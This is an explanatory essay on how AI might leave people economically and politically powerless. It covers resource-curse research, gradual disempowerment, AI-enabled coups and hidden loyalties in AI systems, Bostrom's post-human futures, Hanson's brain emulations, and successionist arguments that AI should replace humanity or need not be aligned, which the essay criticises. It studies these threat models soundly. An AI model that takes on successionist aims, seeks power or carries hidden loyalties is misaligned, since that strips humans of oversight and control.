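Several countries extended the vote when they needed large armies. Sweden introduced full conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle", and parliament gave nearly all men the vote in 1909. About 60% of British men could vote before the First World War. In 1918 parliament extended the vote to almost all men over 21, and to 19- and 20-year-olds who had served in the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after years of sending 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam without letting them vote.

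Mass armies also changed how governments taxed the rich. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in 2010 that countries which raised mass armies for the First World War increased taxes on the rich far more than countries which didn't. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1913 to 77% in 1918. In a later study with Massimiliano Onorato, they traced the size of armies in thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Armies grew once railways could move and feed huge numbers of men, and shrank once precise long-range weapons made such numbers less useful. If soldiers' bargaining power helped to win the vote, that power came from railways, and a later technology could remove it.

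The link between military service and the vote has many exceptions. Prussia conscripted men from 1814 but until 1918 weighted their votes by the tax they paid. Swiss men did compulsory military service for generations, while women there had no national vote until 1971. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. The Soviet Union had one of the largest conscript armies in history but did not hold free elections.

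The main rival explanation for why governments extended the vote is fear of revolution. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen studied Europe between 1820 and 1938 and found that governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries. Rulers can fear an uprising even by people whose work they don't need. To the extent that this fear won people the vote, their future influence depends more on whether AI can police them than on whether it takes their jobs.

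The evidence on taxes is more direct. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. They tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people got, but not when taxes rose relative to incomes. The economist Jonathan Weigel studied an experiment in the Congolese city of Kananga, where officials collected a property tax in some neighbourhoods, chosen at random, and not in others. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 31% more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or send in an assessment of its work. This shows that taxed people demand more of a say, although a government may still ignore them.

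Rulers also need people to cooperate without constant force. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most people pay their taxes without direct enforcement, and that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police. They cite public education as another product of this dependence. Research they cite by Agustina Paglayan suggests that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schools after internal rebellions because they wanted to teach children to obey, not because they respected what people wanted.

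### Losing one role, and losing rights while still needed

Many governments no longer need most of their citizens as soldiers. Britain ended conscription in 1960, the United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and France followed around the turn of the century. None of them took away anyone's vote as a result. This is some evidence against the third premise, though these governments still needed their citizens' taxes and work, and AI might remove every need governments have for their citizens within a few decades.

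The American South shows that being economically needed isn't enough to protect people's rights. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred states from denying the vote because of race. But after federal troops withdrew, southern states evaded it with literacy tests, poll taxes and violence. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. The amendment stayed in the constitution throughout, and Black workers remained essential to the cotton economy. Most got the vote back only after 1965, when Congress sent federal officials to register them.

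This strongly supports the fourth premise but is a problem for a simple version of the first. Defenders of the dependence argument can reply that being needed by rulers is necessary for lasting political power but not sufficient. To test that reply, we have to find people whose rulers hardly need them.

### Oil states as a test

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents, which are payments for access to something it controls, usually oil, rather than from taxing its people's work. According to the theory of the resource curse, this money tends to make governments worse and often leaves ordinary people poorer. A ruler with oil can keep taxes low, so fewer people demand a say in government. He can also buy off opponents and pay for a large police force, and he has little reason to develop industries whose workers might organise against him.

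Ross tested the political part of this theory statistically in 2001, using data from 113 countries. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income, religion and other differences. He estimated that oil dependence as high as Nigeria's or Kuwait's lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale of democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this result in 2011. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't isolate the effect of oil, because the two countries differed in many ways before either drilled for it. Reliance on oil can also be a result of bad government. Suppose two countries each earn $10 billion from oil. The first has $90 billion of other income, but the second has only $10 billion because its rulers scared businesses away. Oil makes up 10% of the first economy and 50% of the second.

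Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, using data on 168 countries from as early as 1800. They tested whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil or minerals. Over the long run they did not, and if anything they became more democratic. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958 while it depended on oil.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long time span of Haber and Menaldo's data hid a change. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, so rulers had less of it to spend. Then governments took over their oil industries and prices soared. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data and found that oil hindered transitions to democracy only after these changes.

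Their explanation fits the theory well, since the theory is about money that reaches the ruler. But they proposed it after seeing the long-run results, and it limits the relevant evidence to a few decades. Oil money has probably helped existing dictators stay in power since the 1970s. There is less reason to think it turns established democracies into dictatorships, which is what people in rich democracies would most want to know about AI.

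Dictators with similar amounts of oil have also treated their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they face a serious threat of revolt. Oman's sultan had fought a long rebellion in the south, whereas the president of Equatorial Guinea could keep the oil money within a small circle.

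*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overlooks this difference when it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

The small Gulf states are even harder to explain with the dependence argument. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, about nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and have almost no political rights. The citizens, whose labour the economy could largely do without, get free health care and well-paid government jobs. Foreign builders are easy to replace, so they have little bargaining power even though the country could not function without them. The citizens live comfortably but have very little power to remove their rulers.

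Norway is the most hopeful case. It had been a stable democracy for over sixty years, with honest officials and a free press, when oil companies found oil there in 1969. The government put much of the oil money into a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 for every Norwegian. Democratic institutions can evidently survive a large government income that doesn't come from workers. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue. The government still needs people to teach, nurse, pay taxes and defend the border with Russia, so Norway isn't evidence of what would happen if a government needed nobody.

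### The intelligence curse

In his essay *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago coined the term for the idea that AI could do to every country what oil has done to some. He wrote that people are the historical fuel AGI would displace. Drago and Laine (2025) expanded the essay into a series, also titled *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will lose their incentive to invest in people.

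Powerful organisations, in their account, look after ordinary people for two reasons: they get money back, and it helps them stay in power. One simple way to combine these is to say that a purely selfish government will spend money on its citizens if:

T + Δp · V > C

C is the cost of the spending, T is the extra tax it eventually brings in, V is what staying in power is worth to the government, and Δp is how much the spending lowers its risk of losing power.

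Suppose a government could spend $1,000 on schooling for each of 10 million children, or $10 billion in all. If the schooling adds $5,000 to each child's lifetime earnings and the tax rate is 30%, the government gets $15 billion back. It would fund the schooling even if nobody could vote it out. Suppose AI then cuts the gain in earnings to $500. The extra tax falls to $1.5 billion, $8.5 billion less than the schooling costs. If staying in power is worth $100 billion to the government, it will still fund the schooling only if doing so lowers its risk of losing power by at least 8.5 percentage points.

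A party facing an election might well think it would lose more than that by closing schools, but a dictator with automated police might not. AI can remove the first reason for looking after people just by doing their jobs, but whether it removes the second depends on elections and the balance of force.

Drago and Laine use this reasoning to answer people who expect parents to go on wanting human teachers. Parents may want them, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, and parents without wages can't pay either.

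"The Intelligence Curse" predicts that the curse from AI will be stronger than the resource curse from oil. Oil runs out, so Saudi Arabia's rulers have a reason to develop other industries, and they also need people to run the country and guard the wells. AI won't run out, and it could do the governing and guarding itself. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, so most governments still depend heavily on taxing what people earn and spend.

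Another difference between an oil field and an AI company is that the company must keep improving its product to stay ahead of its rivals. If competition drove the price of AI close to the cost of running it, AI companies might earn very little rent. But the gains would then go to the businesses that used AI, or to owners of land and energy. A government could tax those gains instead, so competition would not make it any more dependent on its citizens' work.

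Drago and Laine see two ways to escape the curse. A country can have good institutions before the money arrives, as Norway did, or it can keep people at the centre of the economy, for instance with AI that assists them. They don't trust Oman's route, because a ruler who shares money only out of fear can stop once AI lets him spot every plot. They conclude that a country probably has to be a democracy to escape.

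*Position: Token Taxes* recommends that governments tax the tokens, or pieces of text, that language models process, and that they pass the law while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. This is sensible if laws tend to last. But if rulers simply follow their incentives, a later government could keep the tax and stop spending the money on citizens.

### How people could lose influence without anybody taking it

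Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as affecting the economy and culture as well as the state. They think people keep all three roughly in line with human interests through explicit control, such as voting, striking and boycotting companies, and through implicit control, which exists because all three need people to function. For example, a café opens near an office without anyone voting for it, because office workers have wages and like coffee. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

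Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, so companies mostly make what people want. Most consumers get their money by working. If machines did that work instead, companies would increasingly produce for the machines' owners, for other companies and perhaps for AI systems that controlled their own assets. Strikes would also put less pressure on companies. A company with a bad reputation may struggle to hire good staff today, but it could use AI that would work regardless of its reputation.

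Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas have depended on people to believe them and pass them on, so an idea that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out. If AI systems also create and spread ideas, a harmful idea could survive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and fairly harmless example. In 2023 a moody chatbot personality called Sydney appeared in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Journalists and users wrote about it, and their writing became part of the text that developers use to train new models. A few lines of instructions can now bring out the same personality in models from other companies.

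Governments could collect taxes from AI companies and hand over administration and policing to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. The politicians would still sign the laws. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 failure-mode analysis, points out that people routinely delegate decisions without losing power, as long as they can change the goals and take the authority back. Delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

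This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because each step can be a choice by somebody who expects to gain from it. Suppose a bank lets AI approve its loans while a rival has a person check each one. The rival is slower and loses customers until it drops the check too. Students who see this stop training as loan officers, and soon the banks can't go back because hardly anybody still knows how to do the job. Employers also face payroll taxes and safety rules for people that don't apply to machines.

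People could lose political power even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that making each system obedient is enough to prevent this. For example, if a hundred companies used obedient AI to lobby a parliament, voters could lose influence.

People could start losing power before AI works on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. If the humans in those teams let AI make their value judgements, but the teams still do better than people working alone, an increasing amount of important work will reflect values that no person chose.

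Kulveit and colleagues' paper describes plausible mechanisms and offers historical parallels, but it doesn't measure how strong the mechanisms are. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared at a leading machine-learning conference as a position paper, a format for arguments rather than new results.

### Whether one loss leads to another

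People who lost influence in one area might use their influence in another to win it back. Voters could tax AI companies, for example, or shoppers could insist on human-made goods. Kulveit and colleagues think this may fail because the areas affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. This makes laws and public opinion more favourable to replacing workers, which makes the companies richer.

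How far this goes depends on the strength of the effect. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence and lose 10 in the economy. Each loss then causes another, r times as large, somewhere else. If r is less than 1, the total loss is:

10 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.5, people lose 20 points in total. If r is 0.9, they lose all 100. But if they react to each loss by winning half of it back, r is −0.5 and they lose fewer than 7. Nobody knows the value of r, or whether it is constant.

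In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for considering only effects that make things worse. Societies in their scenario move towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas historically people who stood to lose from a change have organised and fought it. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects the fight to begin early, because people respond to what they believe is coming. For example, customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, which can make even a sound bank fail. He thinks people's expectations about AI could similarly cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", before the most advanced AI exists.

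He is right that a forecast that ignores opposition is incomplete. AI developers were already calling for a slower pace in 2026, when few people had lost their jobs to AI, so people can clearly react to what they expect before it happens. But opposition can fail. When English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, the government sent some 12,000 troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Workers can win more by striking while employers still need them, so the outcome depends heavily on whether they resist early enough.

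That could be difficult, because the first people to hand decisions to AI are likely to benefit. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company's board tries to overrule its AI's advice and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better business strategy. At that stage, the board members have little reason to feel disempowered.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, is more optimistic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend either on AI that doesn't do what people want or on a few people having taken power. If AI did what people wanted, people could ask it for warnings and advice and fix problems as they appeared. He also thinks handing decisions to well-behaved AI could be good, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. He finds gradual disempowerment less plausible than a bid for power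 by misaligned AI or by a small group of people.

Davidson identifies a gap in the argument, since it isn't obvious why the president and the heads of the largest companies would let themselves lose power if they all had AI that obeyed them. Defenders of the argument can answer that AI in a ministry or company would probably serve the organisation and its targets, and that a leader who interfered would fall behind competitors. That answer is more persuasive for a company with many rivals than for a government that can ban a practice for everyone within its borders.

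### When a few people use AI to seize power

A small group could also take power on purpose. Most people would then become politically irrelevant, but the group would be more powerful than any ruler in history, at least while its AI obeyed it.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* discusses how AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and designing weapons could enable a coup. It names the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officers as the people most likely to attempt one, and warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. The report describes three dangers. AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might be loyal to one leader. Somebody might build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people trust. A few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

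People who plan coups today need help from many others, any of whom might refuse. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many soldiers held back, and lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law.

Suppose each person needed for a plot has a 1% chance of refusing to take part or exposing it, and one such person is enough to stop it. If the plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that none of them stops it is about 0.004% (0.99^1000). If AI reduces the number to 20, the chance is 82%. Real people don't decide independently, and plotters choose people they trust, so the 0.004% figure is too low. Still, a plot that needs far fewer people is much more likely to succeed.

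The two dangers require somewhat different protections. Rules about whom military AI must obey, and checks for hidden loyalties, could make a coup harder without preserving jobs or slowing the spread of AI through the economy. Broad access to powerful AI would make a monopoly on it less likely, but might speed up the competition that Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The dangers can also add to each other, since a country that had already replaced most of its soldiers and officials with AI to save money would be easier to seize.

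### Pensioners and institutions

The usual counterexample is pensioners, who keep their political influence without working, though they live among workers whom the state still needs. Nearly every worker also expects to be old oneday and so has a selfish reason to protect pensions. People in an automated economy might lack this advantage, because the owners of automated factories don't expect to become unemployed workers themselves.

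Voters can't always protect their incomes either. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010, when its foreign creditors demanded spending cuts, even though pensioners could still vote. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on state payments has no other income if they are cut. If everyone lived that way, much more would depend on the government keeping its promises.

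The pensioner reply does show that people can be politically powerful without being economically useful. Governments have also extended rights to people who were of little use to them, including severely disabled people. Moral beliefs help explain this, and AI wouldn't automatically change those beliefs.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, the A-corp, with human owners whom the law can identify. It argues that even if such companies come to control much of the economy, people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and could redistribute money to those who lose their jobs.

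Rich democracies have rarely collapsed. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy collapsed between 1950 and 1990 while its average income was above Argentina's 1975 level. This stability may not carry over to an economy run by AI, even though it could be far richer, because every democracy in their study got rich with the help of its workers. The wealth of the Gulf monarchies hasn't made them democratic.

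Institutions can also survive after losing their power. The British monarch still approves every law, but none has refused one since 1708. Britain might likewise still have elections and a parliament in a century, but with voters and members of parliament unable to change much. The comparison offers some reassurance, because the kings knew they were losing power. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and his son James II fled the country in 1688 after many of his officers deserted him. Voters who still controlled the police and the army would be much better placed to resist than James was.

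### AI representatives and owners' claims

If AI makes organisations more powerful, it could also make citizens more powerful. Everybody might have a personal AI system that reads new laws, negotiates for them and tells them when a politician has broken a promise. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that this would help but objects that companies and states would have AI too. It gives a hypothetical example in which people now have 60% of the world's power, and companies and states have 20% each.

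If AI made individuals, companies and states all five times as powerful, each group's share of power would stay the same. But companies and states can afford more computers. If they became ten times as powerful while individuals became only three times as powerful, individuals' share would fall from 60% to 31%, even though each person could do more than before. Personal AI would therefore help individuals most if governments gave everybody systems about as good as their own, but a government that feared protest would have a reason to withhold them.

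*One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes replacing politicians with AI that represents each citizen. The plan faces the same difficulty, because voters would have to elect leaders willing to set up the system and then give up their own power. The paper calls the plan speculative and even paradoxical.

People who own shares or land wouldn't depend on welfare, but they would keep their property only as long as a government protected it. Uganda's Asian minority owned much of the country's trade in 1972, when the dictator Idi Amin expelled them and seized their businesses. Their usefulness to the economy, which suffered badly afterward, didn't save them. British aristocrats had a gentler decline. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911 and governments taxed large estates heavily, but many noble families are still rich.

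These cases differ mostly in whether the owners lived under courts and a parliament that had reason to protect them. Owners of AI shares would depend on similar protection. If nearly every voter had some, a government that seized them would anger the electorate. If a few thousand families owned almost everything, voters might want to take it from them, and the families would have a strong motive to make sure voters couldn't.

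## How plausible a post-human transition is

People could lose their jobs and their political influence and still live about as long, and think in much the same way, as people do now. A post-human condition would be a deeper change, in which basic features of human life go beyond anything known so far. Bostrom counts a civilisation as post-human if at least one of these is true:

- It has more than 1 trillion people.
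- Life expectancy exceeds 500 years.
- A large fraction of people have cognitive abilities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum.
- Most people have almost complete control over what their senses take in, most of the time.
- Psychological suffering has become rare.
- Some other change has happened that is as large or profound as one of these.

A trillion people would be about 120 times today's population. For people to live 500 years on average, their yearly risk of death would have to stay at about 0.2%, roughly the risk at age 40 in rich countries. If IQ scores followed a bell curve all the way up, the highest score among eight billion people would be about 195 and the cognitive threshold would be about 225, though no test can measure scores that high.

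Bostrom's definition of a post-human condition does not require a change to human nature. Ordinary people who spent nearly all their time in virtual reality that they fully controlled would meet it. Bostrom concedes that the definition is vague and arbitrary.

### Why a plateau might not last

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers without ever becoming post-human. On a plateau, technology stops advancing near or somewhat above today's level.

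Bostrom thinks an endless cycle of collapse and recovery is unlikely, because its cause would have to ruin every advanced civilisation without ever killing everyone. He takes extinction more seriously. He reports that the philosopher John Leslie put its probability at 30% within five centuries, and that the astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving this century. But he adds that such estimates may be biased, because people who think the danger is great are more likely to write books about it.

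His case against a lasting plateau has four premises when written out.

1. The laws of physics allow a post-human condition.
2. At least one route to it consists of steps that people can take one at a time.
3. People will go on developing technology unless something stops them.
4. Short of extinction, nothing is likely to stop them everywhere and forever.

If these are true, each century brings some chance that humanity will leave the human condition, either by becoming post-human or by dying out. If that chance is always h, the probability that humanity is still in the human condition after n centuries is:

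P = (1 − h)^n

If h is 5%, P is 60% after a thousand years, 8% after five thousand and 0.6% after ten thousand.

A low P, the probability that humanity stays in the human condition forever, does not make a post-human future likely, because humanity could go extinct instead. Suppose h, the chance of leaving the human condition in a given century, is 5%. If that consisted of a 4% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a post-human transition, humanity would have only a 20% chance of ever becoming post-human. P would also not be low if h shrank fast enough. If h started at 5% and halved every century, humanity would have a 90% chance of staying in the human condition forever. The likelihood of a post-human transition therefore depends heavily on whether development continues.

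### What could stop development

Physical limits are the least convincing obstacle. Some Greenland sharks live for more than 250 years, so a very long life is physically possible for a vertebrate. Economic limits are more realistic, since a technology can be possible without being worth the money. Until 2003, Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, and no airline has flown them that fast since.

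Bostrom also allows that some machines might be so intricate and so sensitive to flaws that engineers couldn't build them by trial and error or test the parts separately. But such barriers would keep humanity on a plateau only if they blocked every route to a post-human condition, including biotechnology and AI, and he thinks that unlikely.

Research may slow down as the easy discoveries run out. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bostrom answers that difficulty only causes delay, but the delay could be enormous. If one advance took ten years and each later one took twice as long as the one before, the tenth would arrive after about 10,000 years and the twentieth after about 10 million, by which time humanity might well have died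 out. AI that does research could prevent such a slowdown.

People could also refuse to become post-human. *Human Enhancement Ethics* uses "bioconservatives" for people who oppose substantial changes to human biology and "transhumanists" for those who want people to be free to transform themselves radically. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama fears that altering human nature could undermine liberal democracy, because he thinks equal rights depend on everyone sharing that nature. Many countries ban the creation of gene-edited children, and the bans have evidently deterred most scientists. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court sent him to prison for three years.

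Bostrom replies that refusal would have to be worldwide and last for tens of thousands of years, without relying on methods that would themselves transform human life. If a government used mind control to stop research, for example, he thinks the result might already count as post-human. This reply is too easy, because the last item in his definition lets him count almost any drastic method of stopping development as a post-human change. That makes a plateau unlikely partly by definition.

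Bostrom's own work contains a better case for a plateau. In a shorter essay, he considers a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. A singleton would have no rivals to force it to keep developing technology, and surveillance might protect it from revolt. Such a regime seems far off in 2026, but that matters less for an argument covering thousands of years than it would for a shorter forecast.

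Some critics consider posthumanity too vague to assess. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, concludes that the concept is unintelligible and has no moral force. This goes too far for criteria such as life expectancy and population, which are measurable. The related criticism that forecasts of a posthuman transition are unfalsifiable is fairer. The claim that plateaus end has no deadline, and neither does Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture. A forecast that some country will reach a life expectancy of 150 by 2100, however, would be testable.

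### Three routes that people often merge

A post-human transition could involve people who change themselves, digital minds copied from people, or AI with no human ancestors. Evidence that one of these is feasible does little to show whether the others are.

| Route | What would have to be possible | What would drive it | Whether humans survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | Control of ageing, or safe changes to genes and the brain | Patients, parents and rivalry for good jobs | Individuals do; the species may change into another |
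| Digital minds from people | Detailed brain scans, models of brain cells and cheap compute | Demand for cheap skilled labour | Disputed for the people copied; others could live on |
| AI with no human descent | Machines that can run and repair an economy without people | Competition, delegation or a deliberate handover | Only if the machines or their owners leave them enough to live on |

Enhancement needs the least planning, because a drug that slowed ageing would sell whether or not its buyers wanted a post-human future. But world life expectancy has risen by only about six years since 2007, and at that pace it would take more than a thousand years to reach the post-human threshold of 500 years. Nobody has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. Medicine has helped more people reach old age without noticeably raising the maximum, so a post-human lifespan would require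 a breakthrough against ageing.

According to Bostrom, transhumanists see human nature as a "half-baked beginning" that people can learn to remould. Rubin (2009), a critic of enhancement, objects that their enthusiasm for diversity is "perfectly consistent with human extinction". This fits Bostrom's own view that *Homo sapiens* could become extinct by evolving into a new species. But such a change could happen over many generations without anyone dying early, so it would hardly be a catastrophe in the usual sense.

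Engineers would make a digital mind by scanning a brain in microscopic detail, reconstructing its network of neurons and simulating the network on a computer. If the method worked, the simulation would have the original person's memories and personality. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson works out what would follow if such emulations, or "ems", were cheap. An employer could train one em and copy it a million times. He expects the em economy to double every few weeks, with most wages going to copies of about a thousand exceptionally productive people.

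In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, Hanson explains that ems would be poor because their wages would fall to the cost of running the computer, plus a share of the training cost and whatever extra it took to get two good ems to compete for the job. If training cost $1 million and the employer made a million copies, each copy would have to earn back only $1. That wage would be far too low for a biological person to live on.

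Whether a person survives being copied is a new form of an old philosophical problem. If a scan destroyed a woman's brain and one copy woke up with her memories, she might seem to have survived. If two copies woke up, each would have the same claim to be her, but they would be two different people.

Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when brain emulations arrived. That assumption now looks wrong. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Meanwhile, AI not copied from a brain already writes software and helps with research. Brain emulations may still come later, perhaps because AI works out how to make them, but they are unlikely to be the first machines to compete for most jobs.

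AI that is not descended from humans could take over suddenly, or through the many small replacements that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. Its link to humanity would be cultural, since developers train it largely on human writing. Bostrom's population threshold counts persons, so a trillion such machines would not meet it if they were not conscious. If only these non-conscious machines remained on the planet, the outcome would belong with his extinction scenarios.

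### Whether competition would remove what people value

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways digital minds could keep multiplying yet lose everything that makes life worth living. Uploaded people might outsource their arithmetic, then their language and finally their decisions to specialised programs because it was cheaper, until no whole minds were left and perhaps nothing conscious. Or they might stay conscious but spend all their time on drudgery, because anyone who stopped for music or friendship would be outcompeted.

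Bostrom reasons that people enjoy play, art and love because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but that they may not help digital minds. Evolution could also act on uploads quickly, since their population might double in days. Art and humour might survive as a way of showing off one's abilities, as a peacock's tail shows its health, but he replies that an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide the same information using fewer resources.

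A group that falls behind economically does not necessarily die out. Suppose people who enjoy life own 99% of all wealth and it grows by 2% a year, while single-minded competitors own 1% and theirs grows by 5%. After 300 years the first group would be about 380 times richer than at the start but would own less than 2% of the total. Bostrom would still call this a disaster because of what else the competitors' resources could have been used for, and he doubts that the first group could protect its property forever.

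Hanson is less worried, at least about the era of ems. He thinks brains are too complex to take apart and reorganise, so ems would keep the main human capacities, though perhaps with less interest in art, sex or raising children. He expects that being an em would seem good to most of them. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in Econlib (2016) that employers would copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If so, employers' choice of whom to copy could eliminate much of what people value, even if nobody could redesign a mind.

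Bostrom's remedy is to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives. A single country that did this would fall behind others, so he thinks only a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, could make it work. But a singleton could also halt development permanently, and a bad one might be impossible to remove. He claims only that nobody can be confident competition won't have these effects.

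### Whether to welcome successors

Some technologists expect AI to replace humanity and are glad of it. Google co-founder Larry Page has argued that restraining digital minds would be wrong, according to a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that David A. Price, who wrote the essay, had thought AI leaders were either optimists about controlling AI or "doomers" who wanted a pause, until he came across people who didn't mind if AI displaced humanity.

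The best-known of them is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. He told Patel that succession by AI or augmented humans is inevitable because humanity has no unified government or agreed view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

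Patel accepted all four of Sutton's premises, but two are open to doubt. States can agree on one limit without agreeing on how to run the world, as they have for some weapons. Intelligence also doesn't automatically bring power. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, but presidents decide whether to use it. A much larger gap in intelligence might bring power, as it has for humans over chimpanzees. Even then, Sutton's conclusion covers augmented humans as well as AI, so it doesn't imply that AI will replace everyone. He expects superintelligent agents to take several decades, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*.

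Sutton welcomes the transition as a triumph of science and a new stage of the universe, in which beings that understand intelligence design their successors instead of reproducing. He said people can choose whether to regard AI as humanity's offspring. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand the future to them. He would rather give AI good values, as parents try to teach their children good values without planning their careers. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on such values, but he wanted any change to be voluntary. That condition would be hard to meet, because billions of people have never had a say in whether AI should succeed them.

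In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton says that if AI is the inevitable next step in the universe's development, people should embrace it. This doesn't follow. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but their victory would not be good.

A more serious case for succession is that AI could become morally superior to people. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a symposium where speakers argued this, and said it would then be wrong to hold AI back or even align it with human values. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though attending doesn't show that they agreed. If AI systems had richer experiences and treated others better than people do, their interests would surely count for something. That would be a reason to share the world with them, but it wouldn't justify letting people die.

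The quality of the successors is also uncertain. *Should The Future Be Human?* imagines an AI that makes no art, has no interest in philosophy and destroys all records of human history for raw materials. It first asks people like Page whether such a successor would be conscious. Nobody yet has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, so anyone who handed over the world now might be leaving it to machines that experience nothing.

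*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionist ideas attract people because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and seeing replacement as heroic or inevitable is comforting. That may explain why the ideas spread, but it doesn't show that they are false. A reader commenting on *Alignment and Succession*, a critique of the movement, argues for caution about irreversible changes without ruling out every kind of successor forever. That position is reasonable and favours waiting, because people can still choose a successor later but can't undo their own extinction.

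### Irrelevance in a human world

People could become economically and politically irrelevant without a post-human transition. If eight billion people lived to about 80, depended on payments from a fully automated economy, and had no say in how it ran, they would meet none of Bostrom's numerical thresholds. He might still count the loss of control as a comparably profound change.

People could also become post-human without becoming economically irrelevant. If medicine raised life expectancy to 500 years before AI could do every job, people would be post-human by Bostrom's definition and would still go to work, perhaps for centuries. Enhanced people might stay useful for longer than ordinary ones, because they could do work that was still hard to automate.

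In Hanson's scenario, biological humans can't earn wages, yet many grow rich because they own land, shares and machines, as a discussion between Caplan and Hanson on Econlib explains. They live as if retired while ems, which are computer emulations of human brains, run the businesses and the government, according to Big Think's *Economist*. The share of income that goes to wages rises because ems do so much of the work, so an economist who counted ems as people would conclude that human labour had never been more important.

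## How forecasts of these transitions are built

Hanson's claim that an em economy would double every few weeks fits his earlier forecast, which he based on the history of economic growth. Other forecasters extend trends in what AI can do, model how AI speeds up its own development, survey experts or write scenarios. Their dates for similar-sounding events range from 2027 to the 2110s. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about AI, but much of it arises because the forecasters are dating different events.

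### Growth curves

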